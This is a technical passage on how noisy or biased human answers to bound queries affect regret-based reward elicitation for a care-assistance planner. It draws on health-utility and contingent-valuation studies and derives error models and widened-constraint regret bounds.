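*Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* reports a study in Lebanon in which interviewers repeated standard gambles with 21 respondents after three to four weeks and compared 168 pairs of values for states of health. The average value changed by only 0.0092 on a scale where full health is 1, but individual values changed much more. The study does not state the typical size of these changes, but its test statistic (t = 0.549) implies that they had a standard deviation of about 0.22. If both answers in a pair were equally noisy, the error in each had a standard deviation of about 0.15.

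For a reward of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, a normally distributed error of that size would produce a wrong "no" about one time in four. The estimate is rough because it comes from 21 people, some of whom may really have changed their minds in the meantime. Their rankings were likewise consistent on large differences and less so on small ones. All 21 put the same state of health at the top both times, but six swapped the two worst states.

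Adolescents were less consistent. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, 83 participants repeated a standard gamble, and the agreement between the two surveys (Kendall's tau-a) was 0.37 for one health state and 0.25 for another. Tau-a is the share of participant pairs whose values kept the same order in both surveys, minus the share whose values changed order. If there were no ties, 0.25 would mean that more than a third of the pairs changed order.

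Random errors of this kind matter less to health researchers than to a planner, because health researchers mostly want averages over many people. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* concerns a different kind of questionnaire, which measures how much value each of 36 health problems takes away. Agreement between a person's first and second answers was poor for 23 of the 36 problems, but the group averages differed by only 0.004 on average between the two surveys. Members of the public were more consistent than patients. A device that serves one forgetful person has to work with individual answers, because it cannot average over many people.

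### When earlier questions change the answer

Unlike random errors, which are as likely to push an answer up as down, errors caused by earlier questions push it in a particular direction. The best-known evidence for them comes from contingent valuation surveys, which ask people what they would pay for things that have no market price, such as environmental improvements. Many of these surveys ask whether the respondent would pay a stated sum, which gives little information per person. Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen (1991), in *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, showed that adding a second question makes the estimates more precise. The survey asks about a higher sum after a "yes" and a lower one after a "no", much like the first two steps of the elicitation loop.

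How much the second question adds depends on which sums people are asked about, as a calculation made for this report illustrates. Suppose that people's values follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, and that only its centre is unknown. If the first sum is the median value and the follow-up sums are the quartiles, 100 people who answer two questions provide as much information as 125 who answer one. The gain is much larger when the first sum is badly chosen. Suppose that only one person in ten would pay the first sum. After a "no", the follow-up is the median, and after a "yes", it is a sum that one person in a hundred would pay. Then 100 people who answer two questions provide as much information as 300 who answer one.

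All this assumes that a person has the same value in mind for both answers. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* relaxes that assumption and concludes that the two values are highly correlated but "definitely not identical", and that treating them as identical can severely distort the estimates. Hanemann later acknowledged the problem in *One-and-One-Half-Bound Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation* (Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello, 2002), which cites evidence that some second answers may be inconsistent with the first and proposes another format to reduce the bias.

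Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, consider starting-point bias as a possible reason why several researchers had found a significant difference between the distributions of values implied by first and follow-up answers. Random slips that were equally common in both questions would not explain this difference. Under starting-point bias, the first sum asked about influences the respondent's idea of what the thing is worth, and so affects the second answer. They use a simulation to illustrate how far this could distort the estimates, and apply their model to a survey in north-central Iowa.

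Another possible cause is that people refuse the second price on principle, which has little to do with imprecision. Somebody who agrees to pay £20 and is then asked for £30 may suspect that the interviewer is haggling. Errors in these surveys are also hard to express as a share of the scale, because willingness to pay has no natural maximum.

People value states of health on a fixed scale, and the order of the questions has a large effect on their answers. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* describes the two usual orders. In top-down titration, the interviewer lowers the chance of full health step by step. In the ping-pong method, the interviewer alternates between high and low chances, such as 100%, 10% and 90%. According to *Time trade-off*, an article on a related method in which people give up years of life for better health, titration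 produces values 0.10 to 0.15 higher than ping-pong. At least one of the two orders must therefore be off by at least 5–7.5% of the scale, and if one is exactly right, the other is off by 10–15%.

The same article warns that people may answer titration questions strategically, because some answers end the questioning sooner. It also cites evidence that the starting point of the search shifts the values people give. *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* used titration because other people had reported difficulties completing the ping-pong version.

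The elicitation loop always starts in the middle of the reward interval, so starting-point bias would presumably pull rewards towards the middle. In the two-action example, suppose the first query, at 0.5, lowers the respondent's estimate of B's reward from 0.6 to 0.55. If the system keeps asking about B, the answers are "yes" at 0.5, "no" at 0.75, "no" at 0.625 and "no" at 0.5625. Only the last answer is wrong, but the reward interval now runs from 0.5 to 0.5625 and excludes the true reward. No later query can reveal this mistake, or any other wrong answer in the loop. Mistakes could go unnoticed in a similar way on the Value of Health panel's website, which prevented participants from entering illogical answers.

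Other items in the questionnaire can also affect people's answers. Butler and Loomes describe an experiment by Bateman and colleagues in which people ranked the same two lotteries among others that were mostly better or mostly worse. The cash values inferred from the rankings were about 50% higher when the other lotteries were mostly worse. In reward elicitation, the current policy helps determine which state-action pairs come up together, so a carer might judge a needless prompt more leniently in a session full of questions about needless calls.

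### Distorted probabilities

A bound query in the form of a standard gamble has a further source of error, because people do not weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. In the Nottingham experiment, a 4% chance of £30 had an average payout of £1.20, but the average switching point was £4.78. An 80% chance of the same prize had an average payout of £24, but the average switching point was £16.83.

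Enke and Graeber connect this distortion with uncertainty. In their data, people who are less certain of their prices react less to the probability of winning. Their regression predicts that someone who is fully certain will value a 90% chance of the prize at about 85% of the prize, and a 10% chance at about 27%. For someone who reports 50% uncertainty, the figures are about 68% and 36%. Enke and Graeber also made some lotteries harder to understand by writing the probabilities as sums that participants had to work out. This increased both the uncertainty and the distortion.

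The effect on a standard gamble about a reward is less clear. If people simply underrate high probabilities, the gamble overstates high rewards. For example, a respondent who treats a 90% lottery as worth 0.68 will prefer a sure outcome worth 0.8, and the system will wrongly record that outcome's reward as at least 0.9.

But the formal model in *Cognitive Uncertainty* suggests another explanation, that people have only a rough idea of the best answer and so answer closer to the middle of the scale. The answer is a sum of money in a pricing task but a probability in a standard gamble. If so, a respondent in a standard gamble would switch at too low a probability when the reward is high, and the system would understate the reward.

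Some evidence suggests that the direction of the distortion depends on the scale. Butler and Loomes studied preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but then put a higher value on the one they rejected. Their model of imprecise preferences predicts reversals in one direction when people state values as sums of money and in the opposite direction when they state them as probabilities, and their 2007 paper reports both patterns. A fixed correction taken from money experiments could therefore make the answers to standard gambles worse. Repeating the same gamble would not help much, since the distortion is likely to recur.

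### From lotteries and illnesses to rewards

The effects of question order seem the most likely of these findings to carry over to rewards, because they come from the search through thresholds rather than anything specific to lakes or illnesses. Suspicion about haggling should mostly disappear, since the device charges the carer nothing. The carer also can't easily shorten the session by answering strategically, because it is hard to foresee which answers will reduce max regret fastest.

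The size of the errors is harder to transfer to reward queries. Pounds are a familiar unit, and participants in Nottingham could see the whole lottery and all the sums on one sheet. Rewards have no such unit, and the respondent must also leave out later consequences. On the other hand, a direct question about how annoying a prompt is involves no probabilities, and the respondent may have heard a thousand prompts. An unsure range of 15–25% of the scale looks optimistic for someone answering numerical bound queries about rewards, but this is a guess.

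Much also depends on which scale the percentage refers to. If the annoyance of a prompt from the hand-washing device amounts to only 2% of the full scale, a respondent whose errors are 15% of that scale cannot usefully say whether it is 1% or 3%. In the Nottingham experiment, however, the unsure range shrank from £6.55 to £1.00 as the range of possible values shrank from £24 to £4. A carer who compares prompts only with other small annoyances might be similarly precise within that smaller range. The system would still need at least one calibration query to relate that range to the full scale.

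## Models of how an answer can be wrong

A response model gives the probability of each answer, or the permitted answers, for every true reward r and threshold b. The elicitation loop uses the strictest model, in which the respondent says "yes" exactly when r ≥ b. Looser models allow mistakes and differ in how much can be inferred from a single "no". In the two-action example, B is worth 0.6 and the decisive threshold is 0.5, so the correct answer is "yes". The calculations for this example apply the formulas below and do not come from the literature.

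### A fixed chance of error

The constant error rates in Boutilier's model can be written as:

- Pr("yes" | r < b) = p_fp
- Pr("no" | r ≥ b) = p_fn

To keep the presentation simple, he lets the two rates differ between outcomes but not between thresholds. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) uses a single flip probability p for both kinds of mistake. Its respondents choose between two alternatives, such as houses to rent, and the system does not know p. If p is 0.1, the respondent in the example has a 90% chance of saying "yes" at 0.5.

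Each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, so K answers contain pK mistakes on average. The hand-washing device needed about 60 answers to find the optimal policy. If p is 0.1, a carer would get six of them wrong on average and would have about a 0.2% chance of making no mistakes.

*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) describes a version without probabilities, which only limits the share of answers that may be wrong. The limit needs to be somewhat higher than the expected share of wrong answers, because if each answer is wrong with probability p = 0.1, more than six of 60 will be wrong about 39% of the time.

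A constant error rate suits slips but not rough knowledge.

### Errors that become rarer with distance

For a respondent with rough knowledge, the chance of a mistake should fall as the threshold moves away from the true reward. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

Pr("yes") = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(r − b)))

The parameter κ measures the respondent's precision. With κ = 10, a reward r of 0.6 and a threshold b of 0.5, κ(r − b) is 1, and the respondent says "yes" about 73% of the time. If the threshold drops to 0.1, the respondent says "yes" 99.3% of the time. When the threshold equals the reward, "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

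Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, derive this curve for choices between lotteries. They assume that the respondent perceives the value of each option as its expected utility plus a random error, which may come from limited attention or a change of mood, and picks the option with the higher perceived value. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell shape whose width depends on a scale parameter σ. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, so the probability of choosing an option whose utility is higher by Δ is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). In a standard gamble, the sure outcome is worth r and the lottery b, so Δ is r − b. The parameter κ is 1/σ. As σ approaches zero, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1, and as σ grows without limit, it approaches 1/2.

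*Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) uses normally distributed errors instead. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, the probability of "yes" is Φ((r − b)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.15, the rough estimate from the repeated standard gambles in Lebanon, this probability is nearly the same as the logistic one for κ = 10 at a threshold of 0.5, but the two differ at thresholds far from the true reward. At a threshold of 0.1, the logistic respondent wrongly says "no" about once in 150 answers and the normal one about once in 2,300. A system that assumes the normal curve will therefore treat a surprising "no" as much stronger evidence.

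In a third version, the chance of a wrong answer depends on the ratio of the two values. According to *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (2016), under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model the larger value x is chosen over the smaller value y with probability x/(x + y). This is only 55% for 0.6 against 0.5, and the same for 0.06 against 0.05. This form of the model has no parameter for a respondent's precision.

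Precision may also vary from query to query. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) lists versions in which the noise parameter depends on how far apart the two options are. It also suggests that people are least reliable when the options are very close or have little in common. That may be a problem for standard gambles, in which the carer compares a needless prompt with a lottery over the best and worst outcomes.

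Errors of this kind become more frequent as the elicitation loop proceeds, because its thresholds get closer to the true reward. With correct answers about B, the first four thresholds are 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. A respondent with κ = 10 has about a 20% chance of answering all four correctly, compared with 66% for a respondent with a constant p of 0.1.

Rough knowledge and slips can occur together. If λ is the chance of a slip that reverses the answer, the probability of "yes" becomes λ + (1 − 2λ)/(1 + e^(−κ(r − b))). With λ = 0.02, κ = 10 and a true reward r of 0.6, this probability is 72% at a threshold b of 0.5 and 97% at 0.1. Slips add few mistakes when the threshold is near the true reward, but cause most of them when it is far away.

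### Correct answers outside a band

Another approach avoids probabilities and assumes only that the respondent never errs by more than a tolerance ε:

- If r > b + ε, the answer is "yes".
- If r < b − ε, the answer is "no".
- Otherwise, either answer is possible.

An unsure range of 25% of the scale corresponds to ε = 0.125, which permits either answer about B at 0.5.

*Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this kind of error in comparisons between two items. It relates the tolerance to the just noticeable difference, a term from psychology for the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect. Its results hold even if the answers within the tolerance are as unhelpful as possible. For example, suppose a list is in exactly the wrong order and neighbouring values differ by exactly the tolerance. A sorting method that compares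 only neighbours may then leave the list unchanged, although the first and last items differ by many times the tolerance. Bound queries do not accumulate errors in this way, because each one compares a reward with a known number. A "yes" at b means that r ≥ b − ε, however many queries came before it.

The tolerance may vary along the scale. For physical stimuli, the just noticeable difference grows with intensity, so someone who needs a 25% difference cannot tell 0.05 from 0.06 or 0.5 from 0.6. Ajtai and colleagues handle this by measuring on a logarithmic scale, where the tolerance is constant. A planner adds rewards, so it would have to convert the tolerance back to the original scale, where it varies with the threshold.

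The respondent may also be allowed to answer "not sure". A footnote in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* treats this answer as evidence that the reward is within ε of the threshold, but the option also changes what a "yes" means. If the respondent always says "not sure" in that range, a "yes" at a threshold of 0.5 with ε = 0.125 shows that the reward is above 0.625. If the respondent sometimes guesses instead, it shows only that the reward is at least 0.375. Interpreting a "yes" therefore requires knowing how readily the respondent admits to being unsure.

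Zhang and colleagues describe a related rule that gives each answer its own margin of error and limits the sum of the margins. One answer can then be badly wrong if most of the others are nearly right.

### Consistent answers about the wrong value

A respondent may also have a definite but mistaken value in mind for a reward, r′ = r + d, where d is the error. The respondent says "yes" exactly when r′ ≥ b. If r′ is 0.45 for B, the answer at 0.5 is "no" every time. The elicitation loop then receives "yes" at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and places the reward between 0.4375 and 0.5 without receiving contradictory answers.

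Such a shift could arise if the carer includes later consequences in the judgement, or if the lottery in a standard gamble distorts the answer. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the second possibility with a simulated respondent who follows cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people give distorted weights to probabilities. The respondent compares a sure outcome of 0.01 with a lottery that has a 40% chance of 0.25 and a 60% chance of −0.15. The lottery scores 0.0046 higher than the sure outcome under prospect theory, so the respondent prefers it, but it scores 0.0052 lower under expected utility with the same value function. Although the respondent answers correctly by their own standards, a system that assumes expected utility misreads the answer and immediately rules out the true value function. In a longer simulation, the true function was outside the feasible set from 40 queries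 onwards.

If the respondent misjudges every reward by the same amount d, the best policy stays the same, because total occupancy is the same for all policies and every policy's value therefore changes by d/(1−γ). (This follows from the definitions and is not a published result about bound queries.) In the example, however, the system already knows that A is worth 0.5, so a shift that affects only B can reverse the decision.

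The following table gives the chance of a wrong answer about B under four of these models.

| Threshold | Correct answer | Constant p = 0.1 | Logistic, κ = 10 | Tolerance ε = 0.125 | Persistent r′ = 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | yes | 10% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | yes | 10% | 27% | unspecified | 100% |
| 0.5625 | yes | 10% | 41% | unspecified | 100% |
| 0.625 | no | 10% | 44% | unspecified | 0% |
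| 0.75 | no | 10% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

### Answers that depend on earlier thresholds

The shift may come from the questions themselves. In the account that Herriges and Shogren give of starting-point bias, the first sum in a survey influences the value behind the second answer. A simple way to write this for a reward is

r₂ = (1 − w) · r + w · b₁

where b₁ is the first threshold, r₂ is the value that the respondent has in mind afterwards, and w is the strength of the influence, between 0 and 1. The earlier example of this bias, in which a first threshold of 0.5 lowers the respondent's idea of B from 0.6 to 0.55, corresponds to w = 0.5.

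*A model of the anchoring effect in dichotomous choice valuation with follow-up* (Lechner, Rozan and Laisney, 2003) assumes instead that the first sum changes the value just before the first answer. By the formula above, this change alone cannot make the first answer wrong, since an average of 0.6 and 0.5 is still above 0.5. But it brings the value closer to the threshold, which raises the chance of a wrong "no" from 27% to 38% for a respondent with κ = 10.

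The error also depends on whether only the first threshold influences the respondent or every threshold does. Suppose again that w is 0.5 and that the respondent makes no random errors. If only the first threshold matters, the system places B between 0.5 and 0.5625, as before. If every threshold matters, and the respondent's current value moves halfway towards each threshold after the answer, the query at 0.75 raises the value from 0.55 to 0.65. The respondent then says "yes" at 0.625 and "no" at 0.6875, and the system places B between those two thresholds. The true reward is 0.6, so the first interval is too low and the second is too high, and a system cannot correct this bias by always adjusting the answers in the same direction.

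### Which errors repetition removes

Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces errors if they are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make another more likely. For the respondent with κ = 10 and a threshold of 0.5, a single answer is wrong 27% of the time, the majority of nine answers 6.5% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 0.7% of the time.

If the respondent's only error is believing that B is worth 0.45, the majority of 25 answers is wrong every time. When both kinds of error are present, the majority can be wrong more often than a single answer. With r′ = 0.45 and κ = 10, a single answer at 0.5 is wrong 62% of the time, the majority of nine 78%, and the majority of 25 about 90%. This happens because the extra answers give a better estimate of r′, which is on the wrong side of the threshold.

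Escamocher and colleagues prove a result that shows precisely how independence matters. They judge each candidate for the respondent's true preferences by how many answers would have to be mistakes if that candidate were correct. If each answer is independently wrong with probability p, and a false candidate and the truth imply different answers to K of the queries, the false candidate requires K(1 − 2p) more mistakes than the truth on average, with a standard deviation of 2√(Kp(1−p)). With p = 0.1 and nine such queries, the average difference is 7.2 and the standard deviation is 1.8, so the false candidate will rarely require fewer mistakes. More answers help because the difference grows in proportion to K but its standard deviation only in proportion to √K. If the respondent persistently believes the false candidate, however, it requires no mistakes and the truth requires K, so more answers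 only make the system more confident in the wrong value.

Perfectly consistent answers therefore do not show that the respondent is right. No series of bound queries can distinguish someone who wrongly thinks that B is worth 0.45 from someone for whom it really is. A different kind of question, such as a direct comparison, might. If the respondent says that B is worth less than 0.5 but chooses B over A, at least one of the answers must be wrong. This only helps if the same misperception does not affect the comparison.

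The same formula can describe both kinds of error, depending on how long an error lasts. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulates noise in people's answers and also in the preferences behind them. A Bayesian method did best with noisy answers but did not do similarly well in all settings with noisy preferences. For a bound query, suppose the respondent's idea of B varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the respondent forms it afresh for every query, the errors are independent and follow the normal curve. If the same idea lasts a whole session, repeated questions within that session get the same answer, so asking again gives no new information until another day.

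In the tolerance model, Ajtai and colleagues make no assumption about whether repeated comparisons agree, and their algorithms never repeat one. The model therefore covers a persistent shift as well as random errors, as long as the total error never exceeds ε. For a respondent who thinks that B is worth 0.45, ε would have to be at least 0.15.

### Estimating the size of the errors

Repeated queries give a direct estimate of a constant p. Two answers to the same question disagree if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability D = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives

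p = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2

Chen and Liu cite evidence that people's risky choices are consistent about 75–85% of the time on average. If this is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer, the formula implies an error rate of 8–15%. An estimate for one person is much less certain. If 4 out of 20 repeated questions get different answers, the best estimate of the error rate is 11%, but about 4% to 30% is plausible. Respondents may also remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more reliable than they are.

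To estimate κ, the system needs answers at several thresholds around the reward. The threshold at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely gives the respondent's idea of the reward, and the steepness of the change from "yes" to "no" gives κ. With κ = 10, the probability of "yes" for B falls from 75% at 0.49 to 25% at 0.71. The system can estimate both numbers together by maximum likelihood, the method that Chen and Liu use for lotteries. For a bound query, it would choose r and κ to maximise

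−Σ_k log(1 + e^(−z_k · κ · (r − b_k)))

where z_k is 1 if answer k was "yes" and −1 if it was "no". Chen and Liu point out that choices alone do not separate the utility function from the error scale σ, because only their ratio affects the probabilities. Bound queries largely avoid this problem, since the thresholds are known numbers on a fixed scale.

The answers from the elicitation loop are useless for estimating κ, however. They never contradict one another, so some value of r always fits all of them, and the likelihood keeps rising as κ grows. The estimated precision is therefore infinite, however imprecise the respondent is. Chen and Liu require σ to stay above a fixed minimum, which keeps the estimate finite, but the minimum determines the result. To estimate κ, the system has to ask some queries outside the current reward interval, where an answer can contradict earlier ones.

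Contradictions also give a minimum for ε. If the respondent says "no" at 0.5 and "yes" at 0.6, the reward is at most 0.5 + ε and at least 0.6 − ε, so ε is at least 0.05. Further answers can raise this minimum but can't show that ε is small, because answers that are all shifted by the same large amount don't contradict each other. To measure starting-point bias, the system could begin one search at 0.2 and another, on a different day, at 0.8. If only the first threshold matters and its effect has worn off by the second session, the two results should differ by 0.6w.

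A few answers are rarely enough to tell random errors from a persistent shift. Suppose a respondent answers "no" to a test question whose correct answer is known to be "yes". Assume that the error rate p is 0.1 and that one respondent in ten has a shift large enough to reverse the correct answer. The probability that the respondent is unbiased and slipped is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that the respondent is biased and did not slip is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the two explanations are equally likely. After a second "no", a shift is nine times as likely as two slips. If the error rate is 27%, as it is for B at 0.5 with κ = 10, it takes three "no" answers for a shift to become the more likely explanation.

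In practice, the system does not know the correct answers to the questions it most needs to ask. It can use test questions about other outcomes to detect that a respondent tends to answer inaccurately, but the error may differ for the reward that determines the policy.

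## What errors cost, and how wider bounds restore the guarantee

The elicitation loop handles a wrong answer exactly like a right one. Suppose the respondent in the two-action example, for whom B is worth 0.6, answers "no" when the system asks whether B is worth at least 0.5. The reward interval of B becomes [0, 0.5]. A is worth 0.5, so it is at least as good as B throughout that interval, and the system always takes A and reports a max regret of 0. The true regret is 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1. If B were worth 0.95, the same "no" would cost 4.5, and the system would still report 0. (These figures, and all derivations below that name no source, follow from the definitions and do not come from the literature.)

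Asking more questions does not undo the error's effect, because the feasible reward set never grows and every later midpoint is below 0.5. The reported max regret also never rises as questions are added, so a drop in it is not evidence that the answers are good.

A single wrong answer excludes the true reward function, and a long questionnaire is likely to produce at least one. The random problems in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* took somewhat fewer than 100 queries on average to bring max regret to zero. A respondent who answers each query correctly with probability 0.99 has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of answering 100 queries without a mistake. At 0.95 per answer, the chance is about 0.6%.

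Many mistakes don't harm the policy, though. If the respondent wrongly says "yes" at 0.75, the interval becomes [0.75, 1]. This also excludes the true reward, but the system always takes B, which is the best policy.

### Frequent small errors and rare large ones

The loss from a wrong "no" at 0.5 is ten times the distance between B's reward and the threshold. A respondent with rough knowledge rarely makes the mistakes that cause large losses, whereas a respondent who errs at a constant rate makes them as often as those that cause small losses. The table shows the loss from a wrong "no" multiplied by its probability, for a logistic respondent with κ = 10 and for a constant flip probability of 0.1.

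| Reward of B | Regret after a wrong "no" | Expected cost, logistic | Expected cost, constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The logistic respondent's expected loss never exceeds 0.28. If B's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, this respondent answers wrongly more often than the other (about 14% of the time, compared with 10%), but the average loss is smaller (0.16, compared with 0.25). A respondent's error rate is therefore a poor measure of how much value is lost to errors.

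### A bound for errors near the threshold

In the tolerance model, the respondent errs only when the reward is within ε of the threshold, so true regret cannot exceed the reported max regret by much.

1. A wrong "yes" at b means that the true reward is below b by at most ε, and a wrong "no" means that it is above b by at most ε. So if a true reward lies outside its interval, moving it to the nearer end changes it by at most ε. Doing this for every pair turns the true reward function r* into a feasible reward function r′.
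2. Let f be the system's policy and g the best policy under r*. The true regret is r*·g − r*·f, which equals (r′·g − r′·f) + (r* − r′)·(g − f).
3. The first part is at most the max regret of f, because r′ is feasible. The second part is at most ε times the sum of |g(s,a) − f(s,a)| over all pairs. Each policy has a total occupancy of 1/(1−γ), so this sum is at most 2/(1−γ).

The result is

true regret ≤ max regret + 2ε/(1−γ)

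The same bound follows from the simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with an inaccurate model. In the version given in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), an error of at most ε in each reward changes the value of any policy by at most ε/(1−γ). The bound is twice this because the error can make the chosen policy look better than it is and the best policy look worse. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) uses the same reasoning to answer requests for many reward functions with policies already computed for nearby ones.

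No smaller constant would work in general. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, and that the system must ask about both A and B. A's true reward is 0.4 and B's is 0.6, but the respondent says "yes" for A at 0.5 and "no" for B at 0.5. The system always takes A and reports a max regret of 0, while the true regret is 2, which is exactly 2ε/(1−γ). In the original example, A's reward is known, so only the difference in how often the two policies take B matters, and the bound is half as large. The wrong "no" about B gives a true regret of 1, which equals that bound.

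With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible regret is 1/(1−γ), so the extra regret is at most 2ε times that, whatever the discount factor. The unsure ranges of 15–25% that Cubitt and colleagues measured correspond to an ε of 0.075 to 0.125. Errors within those ranges could increase regret by as much as 15–25% of the largest possible regret, which is large but much better than having no limit.

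For additive rewards, the tolerances add up. The hand-washing device has four components, so if the carer can misjudge each by ε, the reward of a pair may be off by 4ε. But if the carer's tolerance is a fixed percentage of each component's range, as the Nottingham lotteries suggest, their sum is the same percentage of the whole scale, so the result need not be worse.

Wrong transition probabilities can affect the plan, as can errors in the respondent's answers. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states a version of the simulation lemma that covers both. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, misplacing 1% of the probability at every step can change a policy's value by up to 0.9. An error of 0.1 in every reward can change it by up to 1. If the device has only a rough model of how the forgetful person reacts to prompts, extremely precise answers from the carer would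 be wasted.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that when a system infers rewards from human behaviour, small, adversarially chosen biases in that behaviour can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies assumptions under which the error in the reward grows only linearly with the error in the model of the human. A linear bound is easier to obtain for bound queries with a tolerance, because each answer concerns a single reward and ε limits the error in units of that reward.

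No comparable bound holds for slips that do not depend on distance, because such a slip can exclude the true reward by any distance up to the length of the scale. If B is worth 0.95, a single mistaken "no" at 0.5 leaves the true reward 0.45 outside the interval. Setting ε to 1 would cover every slip, but then no answer would narrow the interval.

### Reading each answer more loosely

The bound limits the damage, but the system still reports the wrong max regret and still follows a policy that it chose from the wrong set of rewards. Both problems disappear if the system builds the tolerance into its constraints:

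- "Yes" at b means r(s,a) ≥ b − ε.
- "No" at b means r(s,a) ≤ b + ε.

If the respondent never errs by more than ε, the true reward function satisfies every widened bound, so true regret is again at most max regret. The feasible reward set is still a box, so the methods for computing the minimax-regret policy need no changes.

With ε = 0.15, the wrong "no" at 0.5 gives the interval [0, 0.65]. Let x again be the share of occupancy that the policy gives to B. Its regret is 1.5(1−x) if B is worth 0.65 and 5x if B is worth 0. These are equal at x = 3/13, so the system takes B about 23% of the time. The table compares this policy with three ways of keeping the always-A policy.

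| Treatment of the wrong "no" | Share of B | Reported limit on regret | True regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard constraint | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hard constraint, with 2ε/(1−γ) added | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Same policy, checked against the wider interval | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| New policy for the wider interval | 23% | 1.15 | 0.77 |

Only the first limit is false. Adding 2ε/(1−γ) requires no further computation, but here it gives a limit twice as high as the one obtained by checking the policy against the wider interval. Computing a new policy lowers the limit further.

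Wider constraints also protect against errors that repeating queries cannot remove, because the method depends only on the size of the error, not its cause. For the respondent who consistently believes that B is worth 0.45, the hard constraints ended at [0.4375, 0.5]. With ε = 0.15, the same answers give the interval [0.2875, 0.65], which contains the true reward, so the max regret of 0.88 is valid.

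This protection makes the policy worse when the answer is right. With hard constraints, a correct "yes" at 0.5 settles the decision. With ε = 0.15, it leaves [0.35, 1], and the new policy takes A 23% of the time, again with a max regret of 1.15. A logistic respondent with κ = 10 answers this query correctly 73% of the time, so the expected true regret after this query is 0.38 with the wider constraints and 0.27 with hard ones. The wider constraints make the reported limit valid when the error is within ε, but they do not make the policy better on average.

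If B is far better than A, the effect is only temporary. With B worth 0.95, the system next queries at 0.675, and a "yes" raises the lower bound to 0.525. Always taking B is then optimal for every feasible reward, and the decision has taken one extra query.

Researchers have used similar constraints for other kinds of questions. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), Vayanos, Ye and colleagues ask a decision-maker to compare pairs of options, such as policies for allocating housing to homeless people. If the decision-maker prefers the first option, the researchers assume only that its value is at least the second's minus some error. The total error across all answers may not exceed a budget Γ. *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) relaxes comparisons in the same way, with a separate tolerance for each answer.

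If the errors in answers to bound queries have a total budget of Γ, they can raise true regret above the max regret from hard constraints by at most Γ/(1−γ), because any two policies' occupancy frequencies for a single pair differ by at most 1/(1−γ). This is better than the separate tolerance's bound of 2ε/(1−γ) if Γ is less than 2ε, which requires nearly all the answers to be right. With dozens of moderately wrong answers, the separate tolerance gives the better bound.

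Slips need another kind of constraint. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) uses a 0-1 variable for each answer to keep or reverse the direction of its constraint, and limits the share of answers that can be reversed. Vayanos and colleagues object that this is too conservative because it allows mistakes even when one option is clearly better, whereas they allow mistakes only when the preference is marginal. Their argument is convincing for errors that come from rough knowledge, but a carer can press the wrong key even when one option is clearly better.

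### How narrow an interval can become

With hard constraints, each midpoint query halves the reward interval. With wider constraints, a query at the midpoint of an interval of length w leaves one half plus the tolerance, so the new length is

w → w/2 + ε

The length stops changing when w = w/2 + ε, which gives w = 2ε. After k answers about a reward that was initially between 0 and 1, the length is 2ε + (1 − 2ε)/2^k. These are the lengths for ε = 0.05:

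| Answers about the reward | Hard constraints | Wider constraints, ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.156 |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 0.114 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.104 |

Most of the narrowing happens in the first four answers. After eight answers, hard constraints are valid only if the respondent is precise to 1/256 of the range. If the respondent has a tolerance of 0.05, the same answers justify an interval about 26 times as long as the one hard constraints give.

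The system can also run the noise-free loop and widen the bounds afterwards. The interval's length is then 2ε + 1/2^k, or less if a bound reaches the end of the original scale. After four answers with ε = 0.05, this is at most 0.163, only slightly more than the 0.156 from widening during elicitation. However, the system must store the thresholds and the original answers, whereas widening during elicitation lets it identify which intervals it can no longer narrow.

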